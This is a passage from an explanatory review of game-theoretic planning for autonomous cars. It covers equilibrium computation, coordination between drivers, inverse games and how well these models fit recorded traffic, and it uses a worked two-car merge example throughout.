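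The program works back through the coarse five-second game in half-second steps. At each grid point, it tries every action of the car against every response of the human, and adds the value of the resulting state. The table then contains the best total reward the car can expect from each state. Fisac and colleagues compute it in advance, so the car only has to look up values while driving. The detailed planner uses a local form of iterative best response to find half-second plans, scoring each by its own reward plus the table's value.

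In a simulated merge, the car had to overtake a human-driven car in the next lane and then move into that lane. It succeeded only with the table. With the half-second planner alone, it overtook but never changed lanes. When the car started behind the human-driven car in the same lane, it accelerated and then braked with the half-second planner alone, but overtook when the planner also had the table.

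The table could have helped simply by letting the car look further ahead. To test this, Fisac and colleagues extended the detailed planner's horizon to 2 seconds and tried several starting guesses. The planner still failed to overtake, and it no longer ran in real time. They conclude that the way the game models the drivers' reactions to each other matters. But 2 seconds is much shorter than the table's 5 seconds, so the test does not fully separate the two explanations.

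The table doesn't extend well to more cars. A third car that keeps to its lane would add another relative position and relative speed, and the grid would grow to about 320 million points. Fisac and colleagues therefore considered only pairs of vehicles. A different road layout would also need its own table.

### When one optimisation is enough

Some games have a potential function, a single number that every player is in effect trying to reduce. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, use a condition under which driving games have one. Each player's cost must consist of a part $S_i$ that depends only on that player's own plan and a part for each pair of players, and the two players in a pair must share the same pair cost:

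$$J_i = S_i(u_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij}(u_i, u_j), \qquad C_{ij} = C_{ji}.$$

The potential function adds up everyone's own costs and counts each pair once:

$$\Phi = \sum_i S_i + \sum_{i<j} C_{ij}.$$

If one player changes its plan, only that player's own cost and pair costs change, so $\Phi$ rises or falls by exactly as much as $J_i$. At the minimum of $\Phi$, no player can reduce its cost by changing only its own plan. An ordinary optimiser can therefore find a Nash equilibrium by minimising the single function $\Phi$.

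The two-car merge is a potential game. Its potential is $a_A^2 + a_B^2 + 0.1\,(10 - x)^2$ when A goes first by less than 10 metres, and minimising it gives the Nash solution of 0.46 for each car. The team solution differs because its objective includes the gap penalty twice.

Shared collision terms help to satisfy the condition because the distance between two cars is the same from either side. A penalty that depends only on distance is symmetric if both drivers give it the same weight. If one driver gives it half the weight, doubling that driver's whole cost function restores the symmetry without changing which plan is best. But a tailgating penalty that applies only to the driver behind does not fit, because the driver in front has no matching term.

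A potential function also makes iterative best response more reliable. Whenever a player lowers its own cost by changing plan, $\Phi$ falls by the same amount, so the players can't return to an earlier set of plans. The iteration may still converge slowly, as it did in the two-car merge.

*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let players choose lanes as well as speeds. On each player's turn, the program marks the stretches of each lane that are free of other cars at each time step. It links two stretches if the car can get from one to the other in one step, forming a "graph of convex sets". A plan is a path through this graph, with a position and speed inside each stretch. Finding the best path is hard in general, so the program solves an easier version in which a car may take fractions of several links at once. In the simulations, the solutions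 hardly ever contained fractions, so the program was finding each player's best response or something very close to it.

In this game, each car's cost depends only on its own plan, and the cars affect each other only through shared safety rules, so the potential is the sum of all the cars' costs. In a simulation with six cars, two of them in a lane that was ending, the cars reached an equilibrium after two rounds. The order in which the cars take turns can affect which equilibrium they reach, as in the merge with a strict gap.

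Liu and Liu instead save time by stopping the calculation early. Their simulated intersection has five cars, which plan 2.4 seconds ahead and replan every 0.24 seconds. Each time, the program starts from the previous plan and takes only two or three Newton steps towards the minimum of the potential. This took much less time than a thorough search. The error was small while the cars were far apart but grew near the middle of the intersection, where the cars are closest together and the game changes most between one plan and the next.

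A neural network can provide the starting guess for computing an equilibrium. In *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025) trained one on recordings from two unsignalled American intersections in the INTERACTION dataset. The network proposes a plan, and an optimiser then improves each driver's plan in turn. The scenes contained three or four vehicles on average, and the plans covered only one second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser requires a lot of computation, so speed remains a problem.

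They also give each driver a learned weight, and interpret small weights as a sign of aggressive driving. The weight multiplies the driver's whole cost, so it can't change an exact best response. Yet removing the weights raised the average error at one intersection from 0.26 to 0.55 metres. The weights may affect how far the optimiser moves from the network's first guess before it stops. If so, the program's plans are not exact equilibria, and the proof that it converges with exact best responses does not directly apply to them.

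### How many cars, and how quickly?

Restricting the players' choices can make a game very fast to solve. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* gives each of two players a menu of up to 160 strategies. It searches the combinations with a particle swarm, a set of random guesses that drift towards the best ones found so far. Solvers that let players choose any motion take longer, and adding discrete choices such as lanes takes longer still:

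| Solver (2026) | Game | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework* | 2 players, 160 strategies each | Under 0.05 s |
| Zhang and Tsiotras | 4 miniature race cars | Usually under 0.13 s |
| *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games* | 4 simulated road vehicles, unoptimised code | 10.4 s |
| Käfer and colleagues | 6 simulated cars, with lane choices | 297 s |

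The times come from different computers and different games, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Käfer and colleagues' program took about five minutes to plan nine seconds of driving, but it also searched through lane changes that the faster solvers don't consider. The 10.4-second time is for a traffic simulator, which doesn't have to keep up with a moving car.

A solver can now realistically compute a local equilibrium between three or four cars in about a tenth of a second. The race cars are the best evidence, because the solver had to keep up with real vehicles as they overtook and drove side by side on a tight track. However, a single planner supplied the trajectories for all four cars, so none was driven independently. The evidence from public roads is more limited, but Shu and colleagues' shuttle bus had to plan every 0.1 seconds and did so with time to spare.

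Zhang and Tsiotras simulated larger games, with up to eight cars. Every pair of cars needs its own collision constraints, so the total over their 20-step horizon rises from 80 for two cars to 2,240 for eight. They expect this growth to limit their approach to a moderate number of closely interacting vehicles.

Qiu and colleagues note that most game-based planners have handled five players or fewer. Busy roundabouts have more cars than that, so they train a network to choose which ones to include. Because solving time grows with the cube of the number of players, this selection would typically cut it to between an eighth and a sixty-fourth. Training a network to make yes-or-no choices is difficult, because a small change in the network usually doesn't change the choice. During training, they therefore let the network include each player partially, by multiplying the cost of interacting with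 that player by a number between 0 and 1. The training favours low costs, few players and numbers close to 0 or 1. When the planner is running, a threshold turns each number into a yes or no.

Uncertainty about what other drivers want makes the games larger again. A car might need one plan in case the driver ahead yields and another in case they don't, both starting with the same move. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, combine these possibilities in one game and weight each by how likely it seems. They judged existing solvers, including ALGAMES, too slow for this, so they wrote an approximate one, which they report is faster and handles larger games better. They have run the controller on real robots but have tested it for driving only in simulation.

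## What if the drivers expect different outcomes or want different things?

The two-car merge also has a Nash equilibrium in which B goes first. A starts 2 metres ahead, so the cars must brake and accelerate harder to switch order. A brakes at 0.70 metres per second squared, B accelerates at the same rate, and B merges 9.1 metres ahead. Each driver's cost is 0.56, compared with 0.25 when A goes first, but neither can lower it by changing only their own plan. With B already speeding up, A's cost would be at least 2.5 if it got in front.

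The definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two the drivers will play, and each may expect a different one:

| A expects | B expects | A's acceleration (m/s²) | B's acceleration (m/s²) | A's lead (m) | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A first | +0.46 | −0.46 | 9.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B first | B first | −0.70 | +0.70 | −9.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A first | B first | +0.46 | +0.70 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
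| B first | A first | −0.70 | −0.46 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

If each driver expects to go first, both accelerate, reach the merge 0.1 metres apart and collide. If each expects to yield, both brake and are again 0.1 metres apart, but at a lower speed. If they keep replanning with the same expectations, they keep braking until both stop in a deadlock.

The cause here is the drivers' different expectations, not selfishness, because both would be better off if A went first. Agreement is harder when their interests conflict. If going first were worth 0.5 to either driver, each would prefer the equilibrium in which they go first.

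Drivers who notice the problem halfway can still recover, but the merge will be tight. Suppose both have been accelerating for two seconds when B gives in. B then has to brake at 1.4 metres per second squared while A accelerates at the same rate, and they merge only 6.4 metres apart.

There are two equilibria because the gap penalty depends only on the distance between the cars. The penalty is the same whether a car is 10 metres ahead or 10 metres behind, and it is highest when the cars are alongside each other. A solver that improves its plan in small steps can't get past that peak, so whether its plan puts the car ahead or behind depends on where the solver started.

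### How often do planners disagree?

In Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' simulation of pedestrians in a hallway, nearly all the solutions from 500 random starts fell into three clusters, which differed in who made room for whom. The same thing happens with cars. Le Cleac'h and colleagues started ALGAMES from 20 random sets of trajectories at a ramp merge and got two kinds of solution, one where the merging car went first and one where it yielded.

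The number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of players. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) found two kinds of equilibrium when two players cross paths in an open space, and eight when three do. In six of the eight, the players cross one at a time, each in a different order. In the other two, all three circle round one another, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

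Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated 100 merges between two cars that planned independently, and gave the cars very different starting guesses. In a third of the merges, the cars first planned for different outcomes, but as they replanned, the number of mismatches fell to two. In one example, each car at first planned to let the other go, and 0.2 seconds later both planned for the ramp car to go first. Cars can come to agree when an equilibrium becomes impossible, for instance because a car would have to brake harder than it can or leave the road. Where the disagreement lasted, neither car's plan changed much.

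Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*. Their simulated cars also replanned at every step, but each chose the equilibrium best for itself. Almost all the scenarios ended in a collision, including a merge across a three-lane motorway.

The cars in the ALGAMES test disagreed only because of their starting guesses, so once their plans matched, nothing made them diverge again. Engle and colleagues' cars went back to their own preferred outcomes each time. They also moved in one-second steps, whereas ALGAMES can replan almost 70 times a second. Replanning seems to repair accidental disagreements fairly well, but not conflicts of interest. Neither test shows how often planners would disagree in real traffic, because the researchers set up the disagreement in both.

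Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatched equilibria may also explain some crashes between human drivers. They cite a 2013 report in which drivers who misjudged another's path or speed contributed to at least 13% of US crashes. But a driver can misjudge a speed without expecting the cars to go in any particular order, so the figure is weak evidence that mismatched equilibria cause crashes.

### What settles who goes first?

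Which equilibrium the solver finds hardly matters in a traffic simulator, because one program moves all the cars. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* therefore uses whichever passing order results from the starting guess and the parameters. A car among independent drivers, however, needs some way to reach the same equilibrium as they do.

**Priority rules.** Engle and colleagues' planner searches for the equilibrium that minimises an overall objective, such as

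$$J = \alpha J_1 + (1-\alpha) J_2.$$

If every car used the same objective to choose an equilibrium, they would normally all choose the same one. At a simulated four-way intersection, car 1 crosses first if the weight $\alpha$ in the objective is at least 0.5, and car 2 crosses first otherwise. An outside authority could set the weights, for example to reflect right of way. Searching for the equilibrium often takes seconds, which is too slow for driving.

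A rule works only if both drivers apply it to the same facts. Suppose the rule at the merge is that the car in front goes first, and each car measures A's 2-metre lead with an error of 2 metres (one standard deviation). The cars will disagree over which of them is in front about 27% of the time.

A driver can also settle the order by moving early. In the two-car merge, "B first" is an equilibrium only while A's projected lead, meaning its lead at the merge if both cars held their speed, is less than about 8.6 metres. Beyond that, A does better to stay in front even if B is accelerating, although a solver that checks only small changes may still return "B first". The threshold drops over time because the cars have less time left to change places. If A accelerates at 2 metres per second squared from the start while B holds speed, A's projected lead passes the threshold after 0.8 seconds.

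B can try the same thing. If both accelerate equally, A's lead stays at 2 metres and they approach the merge faster without having settled who goes first.

When drivers share a strict constraint, they also have to agree on how to divide the work of satisfying it. ALGAMES gives them equal multipliers, which Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe as a kind of fairness. But an equal split exists whichever driver goes first, so it doesn't determine the order.

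**Inference.** Instead of choosing an equilibrium, a car can work out which one the others are already playing. It starts with a belief, a probability for each possibility $\theta$, and updates it after every observation:

$$b_{k+1}(\theta) \propto p(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, \theta)\, b_k(\theta).$$

Driver A reweights each possibility in proportion to how well it predicted what B did. Suppose A starts out thinking "A first" and "B first" equally likely, and measures B's speed with a typical error of 0.5 metres per second. After half a second, B appears to have slowed by 0.2 metres per second, which raises the probability of "A first" to 65%. After a full second, B appears to have slowed by 0.4 metres per second, and the probability rises to 95%.

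Peters and colleagues used this principle, with a technique called particle filtering, to build a planner for a robot moving among people. The planner solves the game from 50 random starting guesses to sample the possible equilibria, then predicts everyone's next position under each one. It gives more weight to equilibria whose predictions are accurate, and the robot plays its part in the most likely one.

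In 100 simulations with one robot and two people, all three players had lower costs when the robot used the planner than when it picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. The planner ran in nearly real time because updating a solution took only about 2 milliseconds. With five players and 150 starting guesses, each planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

The simulated people had the cost functions the robot assumed and had already agreed on an equilibrium, but neither may be true of real people. The robot also can't recognise an equilibrium that none of its starting guesses led to. The method relies on the others having already decided what to do, so two cars that each wait to see what the other is doing may learn nothing.

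**Opinion dynamics.** Two cars from the same company run the same software, so in a symmetric situation they may make the same choice. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite news videos of self-driving cars from one company blocking each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots. The researchers attribute this to the identical software, which is plausible, although a video can't show why a car stopped.

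Their remedy gives each car an "opinion" $z$, a number that is positive if the car is inclined to go and negative if it is inclined to yield. A simple version for two cars is

$$\dot z_A = -z_A + \lambda \tanh(z_A - z_B), \qquad \dot z_B = -z_B + \lambda \tanh(z_B - z_A).$$

The first term makes an opinion fade over time. The second strengthens it if the other car is less inclined to go, and the tanh function limits this effect. The attention $\lambda$ determines which term dominates. With time in seconds and $\lambda = 2$, a small difference between the two opinions grows about twentyfold in a second, from 0.01 to 0.2. The opinions then settle near +2 and −2, so one car goes and the other yields. If both cars start out inclined to go, their shared inclination fades. Below $\lambda = 0.5$, differences fade too, and the cars stay undecided.

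If the cars' opinions were exactly equal, they would stay equal, but small sensing errors are enough to separate them. The cars don't need a radio link, since each can infer the other's opinion from how it drives. In Qi and colleagues' ramp merge, each car infers the other car's opinion from whether that car is driving in the upper or lower half of its speed range.

They compared four strategies in a narrow simulated corridor where one car has to pull aside for the other. Two of the strategies always play the same equilibrium, one the equilibrium in which car 1 pulls aside and the other its mirror image. A third gives way to whichever car is closer to the narrow part. These are the success rates over 100 runs of each pairing, in per cent:

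| Car 1 ↓ / Car 2 → | Always equilibrium A | Always equilibrium B | Closer car first | Opinion dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always equilibrium A** | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| **Always equilibrium B** | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| **Closer car first** | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| **Opinion dynamics** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even when both cars followed the same priority rule, they failed in 24 of 100 runs. The failures happened when the cars were almost equally close, so that noise and delay led them to different conclusions about which had priority. At the ramp, a car using opinion dynamics merged safely in all 100 trials against cars that held a random speed, and in all 100 against cars using the same strategy.

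These results are strong for two cars in simulation, but the other car always had to accept one of the agreed outcomes, and in the merge the cars could change speed instantly. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover three or more cars that all affect one another. A human driver might also change their mind or not have noticed the other car.

In these equations, both cars give each other's opinions a fixed weight. Hu, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, calculate the weights from the game instead. They solve the game once for each combination of choices, and each car's opinion shifts towards the choices that lower its expected cost. In their simulation, two cars approached a toll station and chose between two booths without getting stuck. Hu, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2024), in *Think Deep and Fast*, learned the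 weights from recordings of expert drivers. In simulated car racing, their planner was safer and better at overtaking than one that had only inferred the drivers' costs.

Cars that can exchange messages have more direct options, such as the auction proposed in *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (2025). The auction doesn't help with human drivers, who have no way to bid.

### Working out what other drivers want

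All of this assumes that the drivers know each other's cost functions. Suppose A thinks B gives the gap the same weight as A does, 0.1, but B's real weight is 0.02. A accelerates at 0.46 as planned, but B brakes at only 0.30, so they merge 8.1 metres apart instead of the 9.4 that A expected.

An inverse game works backwards from motion to costs. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parts of the cost functions, such as the weights or the preferred speeds. The usual approach is to find the $\theta$ whose equilibrium is closest to the observed motion:

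$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \lVert x_k^{\text{obs}} - x_k(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $x(\theta)$ is the equilibrium trajectory when the players have costs $\theta$. The problem is nested. An outer search tries different values of $\theta$, and for each one an inner solver has to compute a whole equilibrium. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) writes the outer problem as maximising the likelihood of the observed motion. If the observations scatter around the equilibrium with normally distributed errors of constant size, this gives the same answer as minimising the squared distance.

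The two-car merge is simple enough that we can calculate B's gap weight, $w_B$, by hand from its braking. B's best response satisfies $a_B = -8 w_B s$, where $s$ is how far the gap falls short of 10 metres. B braked at 0.30 and the shortfall was 1.9 metres, so $w_B$ is 0.02. Such a formula rarely exists when the costs and motion are more complicated.

In *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives*, Liu (2023) made the nested search fast enough to use while driving. The program calculates how the equilibrium would shift if $\theta$ changed slightly, then adjusts $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the error, instead of trying values at random. In one simulation, a car merged onto a busy road among six others whose preferred speeds and lanes it didn't know. The planner performed nearly as well as one that knew the true costs, and better than the alternatives Liu tested.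 Liu also ran it on real ground robots, one of which followed a person.

A single best estimate can mislead early in an encounter, when many cost functions fit the car's few observations. The car can instead maintain a probability distribution over cost functions using the Bayesian update from the previous section, with $\theta$ now representing a driver's priorities rather than an equilibrium. A modeller can also fit cost functions offline to recordings of many drivers and use the results as the starting belief.

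Liu made some progress on this with a neural network that outputs a range of possible costs. In a simplified example with one driver, the network gave several separate possibilities when the driver's motion was ambiguous and a single one when it was clear. But when the motion was unlike anything in the training data, the network could give a wrong answer with high confidence. Zoox described a similar fault in its recall after the Las Vegas crash.

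More recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach to observations richer than a list of positions. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) allows players to choose randomly between trajectories, so its equilibrium is a set of probability distributions. This could describe a driver who lets people in on some days but not others.

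*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) deals with players who may be wrong about one another. In the merge where A misjudged B, an observer who assumed that the two drivers were in equilibrium would calculate A's gap weight from A's acceleration and get 0.03, when the true weight is 0.1. The observer would mistake A's error about B for weaker interest in the gap.

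### How much do drivers care about each other?

Drivers may differ in how much they care about other people's delay and comfort as well as their own. Psychologists call this social value orientation, and measure it as an angle $\varphi$. In a game between two drivers, driver $i$ minimises

$$\cos\varphi_i\, J_i + \sin\varphi_i\, J_j.$$

At 0° the driver considers only their own cost, at 45° they weigh both drivers' costs equally, and at 90° they consider only the other driver's cost. A driver with a negative angle gains from making things worse for the other driver.

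In the two-car merge, suppose B is at 45° and A is selfish. B brakes at 0.63 and A accelerates at only 0.32. A's cost falls from 0.25 to 0.12, while B's rises to 0.42. Their total cost is slightly higher than when both were selfish, because B now makes most of the speed adjustment. If both are at 45°, they reach the team solution.

In *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used this angle to predict human drivers. Their program estimates each driver's angle from recent motion and uses it to compute a Nash equilibrium. On recordings of motorway traffic, accounting for social value orientation reduced errors in predicting drivers' trajectories by 25%. This is good evidence that drivers differ in a way the angle helps to capture, but weaker evidence that the angle measures consideration for others, because an extra adjustable number for each driver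 can improve predictions even if it measures something else.

Seferlis (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning For Autonomous Vehicles*, combined the angle with approximate Bayesian updating and tested the method in simulated ramp merges and unsignalled intersections. The average prediction error was close to zero, better than for any method without the updating. However, the simulated drivers behaved as the model assumed, and in most of the examples the program's first guess was within 20° of the true angle. These conditions made the test much easier than predicting an unfamiliar driver in real traffic.

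### When motion doesn't reveal the cost

Several different cost functions can produce exactly the same motion. Multiplying a driver's whole cost by two, for instance, changes nothing the driver does. Modellers deal with this by fixing one of the weights, so that the others are relative to it. Other ambiguities are harder to remove:

- A term in the cost may never come into play. If two cars stay far apart, their motion is consistent with any weight on closeness.
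- Two unknowns may have the same effect. In the two-car merge, a B who wants a 10-metre gap with a weight of 0.1 brakes at 0.46. So does a B who wants 15.2 metres but cares a tenth as much.
- Consideration can look like caution. A driver at 45° with a gap weight of 0.1 behaves exactly like a selfish driver with a gap weight of 0.2, because a wider gap benefits both cars.
- The split of a shared constraint may reflect costs or just the choice of equilibrium. If one driver gives up half a second and the other 1.5, their costs may still be identical. Only by assuming equal multipliers can an observer conclude that the first driver minds adjusting three times as much.
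- A driver who yields may be patient, or may simply have expected the other driver to go first.

Some of these ambiguities don't matter to a planner until the situation changes. The B who wants 10 metres and the B who wants 15.2 both brake at 0.46, so A can plan correctly without knowing which one it has met. But if A started 6 metres ahead instead of 2, the first B would brake at 0.23 and the second at 0.42, so a planner that had assumed the wrong B would predict the wrong response.

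Observing a driver in different situations can distinguish between explanations of their behaviour that fit a single situation equally well. But a car at a merge usually meets each driver only once, for a few seconds. Even if it watched the same driver at more merges of the same kind, it could never tell whether they were considerate or cautious. It would need to see the driver do something that helps only the other person, such as letting someone in from a side road while stuck in a queue.

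### Moving to find out

A car can also create an informative situation itself. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, another 2016 paper by Sadigh and colleagues, the planner rewards the car for actions that should reduce its uncertainty about a human driver. For example, the car might edge towards the driver's lane, because an attentive driver will react and a distracted one probably won't. In simulation and in a study with human participants, this gave significantly better estimates of the driver's state than just watching.

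The two-car merge shows the benefit and the drawback of such a probe. A doesn't know whether B's gap weight is 0.1 or 0.02. If A accelerates at 0.46, B will brake at either 0.46 or 0.30, a difference of 0.16. If A holds its speed instead, B has more of the gap to make up and will brake at either 0.86 or 0.56. That difference is 0.30, nearly twice as large, so A can tell the two kinds of driver apart sooner. But if B has the lower weight and A holds its speed all the way to the merge, the cars will be only 6.5 metres apart instead of 8.1. A therefore has to probe early and briefly, while it still has time to make up the gap itself.

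A probe can also change the outcome it is meant to reveal. When a car inches into an intersection, the other driver may take the movement as a claim to go first and yield for that reason. The car gets through, but the probe doesn't show whether the driver would have yielded anyway.

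## Do people drive as the games predict?

A car that plans by computing an equilibrium relies on other drivers to behave roughly as the equilibrium predicts. Some researchers have tested whether they do by comparing computed trajectories with recorded traffic. Others have studied how people decide, which is harder to observe.

### A game fitted to 819 vehicles

Khakpour and colleagues tested whether a differential game could control the cars in a traffic simulator. They used recordings of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three with traffic lights and one without. They fitted the game to 819 vehicles and kept another 96 for testing.

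Each driver has ten parameters: a preferred speed, a delay in noticing what others do, and eight weights in the cost function.

The fitting is an inverse game, which the program solves with the kind of nested search described earlier. It makes 28 guesses per driver in each of two passes. It compares simulated and recorded positions at each instant, so a car that follows the right path a second late has an error equal to the distance it travels in a second.

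The fitted game reproduced the recorded trajectories with an average error of 1.00 metre. This is only limited support for the equilibrium, because the fitting also used each car's recorded end point and arrival time, and ten adjustable numbers per driver can fit many different trajectories. Khakpour and colleagues also fitted two variants that change only how the drivers' plans depend on each other. In the independent variant, each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the others, while in the cooperative variant, all the drivers minimise their total cost. Both fitted almost as well, with errors of no more than 1.05 metres.

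The three only came apart when they had to predict drivers they had not been fitted to. Khakpour and colleagues divided the 819 vehicles' scenes into ten parts and predicted each part using parameters from the other nine. The models received only the cars' starting states and routes. Since a simulator can't know an individual driver's parameters, each car got the average for its group, such as left-turning cars at traffic lights. For comparison, they also tested SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, and a model that learns a single reward function for all drivers. These are the average position errors in metres:

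| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with an interaction partner | 298 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent variant | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative variant | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Learned reward | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game outperformed the independent variant by 0.47 metres for vehicles with an interaction partner, meaning a car ahead or on a conflicting path within 20 metres, but by only 0.07 metres for vehicles without one. We would expect this difference if drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own aims. It is hard to explain by better tuning, which would have helped both groups.

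The gain is small, though, at about 6% of the error for interacting vehicles. About 90% of the squared error lies along the path, so the models mostly predicted where the cars would go but not when. The test vehicles averaged 3.2 metres per second, so an error of 7 metres amounts to about two seconds. Khakpour and colleagues attribute part of the error to the traffic lights, whose timing the recordings don't include.

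The independent variant also used a poor forecast. Its drivers expect every other car to head for its destination at its preferred speed, as if the road were empty. A forecast in which cars slow down for the car in front might have narrowed the gap. The result therefore favours mutual anticipation only over a naive forecast.

### What the Washington recordings leave open

When the models were also given each car's final position, but not its arrival time, the game model did not predict positions significantly better than the others. All five models had average position errors between 4.09 and 4.41 metres on the 96 test vehicles, and the game model's was the second highest. However, its error against the recorded accelerations was 58% lower than SUMO's.

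The perception delay also didn't carry over to new drivers. The median fitted delay was 1.31 seconds, and including it improved the fit. But an average delay made predictions for the test vehicles slightly worse, so Khakpour and colleagues set it to zero. They regard the delay as an individual trait that a group average can't capture. Removing all the interaction terms from the cost function made no significant difference for the test vehicles, so the ten-part comparison remains the main evidence for anticipation.

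Only 116 of the 819 vehicles were at the intersection without lights, the one most relevant to negotiation. Drivers going straight on there appeared to put about three times as much weight on avoiding conflicts as those at the signalled intersections. But the recordings can't determine this weight, because changing it did not clearly worsen the fit for 71% of the vehicles tested that had a crossing partner.

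The recorded cars stayed too far apart for this weight to have a visible effect. The conflict penalty applies when two cars are on course to pass within about 3 metres of each other, and the median predicted distance in the recordings was 9 to 13 metres.

The missing information matters once the simulated cars get close. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 tight conflicts, which they created from 12 recorded pairs of vehicles by shifting the arrival times to within two seconds of each other, and 43% ended in a collision. Raising the conflict weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced this to 12%, and the stiffer contact penalty eliminated the remaining collisions. With the conflict and steering weights reset, the prediction error for the 819 vehicles fell slightly, from 7.45 to 7.29 metres.

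The recordings are compatible with drivers who care about conflicts ten times as much as the fitted drivers do. The safe behaviour in the final version comes from targets the modellers chose. That is a sensible way to build a simulator, but it means the fit provides very little evidence about what people do in close encounters, where such evidence matters most for a planner.

### Thinking one step ahead of a simpler driver

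An equilibrium requires each driver's expectations about the others to be correct. Level-k models drop this requirement, and drivers in them reason only a fixed number of steps. A level-0 driver acts without considering how others will respond. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 driver assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

In the two-car merge, where A starts 2 metres ahead, a level-0 driver might simply hold speed. The higher levels then follow from the best responses:

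| | Expects the other driver to be | A's acceleration (m/s²) | B's acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | +0.86 | −0.86 |
| Level 2 | Level 1 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | +0.76 | −0.76 |
| Nash equilibrium | Playing the same equilibrium | +0.46 | −0.46 |

A level-1 driver makes nearly all the room, and a level-2 driver expects this and leaves the other driver to do so. If driver A is at level 2 and driver B is at level 1, each has judged the other correctly, and they merge 9.9 metres apart. If both are at level 2, each waits for the other to make room, and they reach the merge 3.9 metres apart, less than the length of a car.

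The independent variant in the Washington study is effectively a level-1 model, because its drivers respond as if other drivers ignore everyone. Its larger errors are therefore also evidence that not all drivers are level-1.

Tian and colleagues built their roundabout planner on level-k reasoning. Some of the same researchers had earlier used it at an unsignalled four-way intersection, where a level-0 driver treated all other cars as stationary obstacles. Level-0 and level-2 drivers both behaved aggressively and level-1 drivers gave way, the same alternation as in the merge. The roundabout planner therefore considers only two types of driver, conservative (level 1) and aggressive (level 2). It compares the other car's actions with what each type would have done, and best-responds to whichever type seems more likely. It revises this estimate so quickly that the latest informative action always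 determines which type it responds to.

In 1,000 simulated encounters with drivers of these two types, the planner succeeded 93.4% of the time. The failures included collisions, driving off the road and deadlocks. This success rate isn't very good, given that the simulated drivers always behaved like one of the two types the planner knows. The planner succeeded in 88.6% of 70 runs against seven people who controlled the other car by keyboard. Tian and colleagues suggest that these people may have driven more aggressively than usual because nothing was at stake.

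In one of those runs, a person accelerated towards the roundabout, noticed how close the cars were getting, and braked. The planner first classified the driver as aggressive, then as conservative, and went ahead. It handled this well, but the person hadn't become a different type of driver within a few seconds, so the model's "type" is better understood as a label for what someone is doing at the moment.

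These trials tested a planner and didn't measure how many steps ahead drivers think. Tian and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people usually reason at levels 0 to 2, but those experiments used abstract games rather than driving.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) gets closer to real traffic, with a model that uses leaders and followers instead of reasoning levels. The model started from the positions and speeds of cars in a video from Canmore, Alberta, and reproduced one scene with three interacting cars and another with four. The intersection in the video had traffic lights, so the comparison included only cars that were allowed to enter. The results show that the model can produce realistic behaviour, but two scenes are too few to establish how often it does.

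### Drivers who make mistakes

Another way to relax the equilibrium is to let drivers make errors, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones. This is called quantal response. If action $a$ would cost a driver $C(a)$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-\lambda C(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\lambda C(a')}},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how precisely the driver chooses. In the "go or yield" table from the start, a ramp driver facing a motorway driver who yields pays 0 for going and 2 for yielding. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is a coin toss. At $\lambda = 1$ the driver goes 88% of the time, and at $\lambda = 3$ almost always. Fisac and colleagues used the same formula for the human driver in their planner.

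In a quantal response equilibrium, every driver responds in this way to the probabilities of the others' actions. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) applies this equilibrium to left turns across oncoming traffic. The turning driver chooses among three accelerations and the oncoming driver among five, so the game is a larger version of the "go or yield" table.

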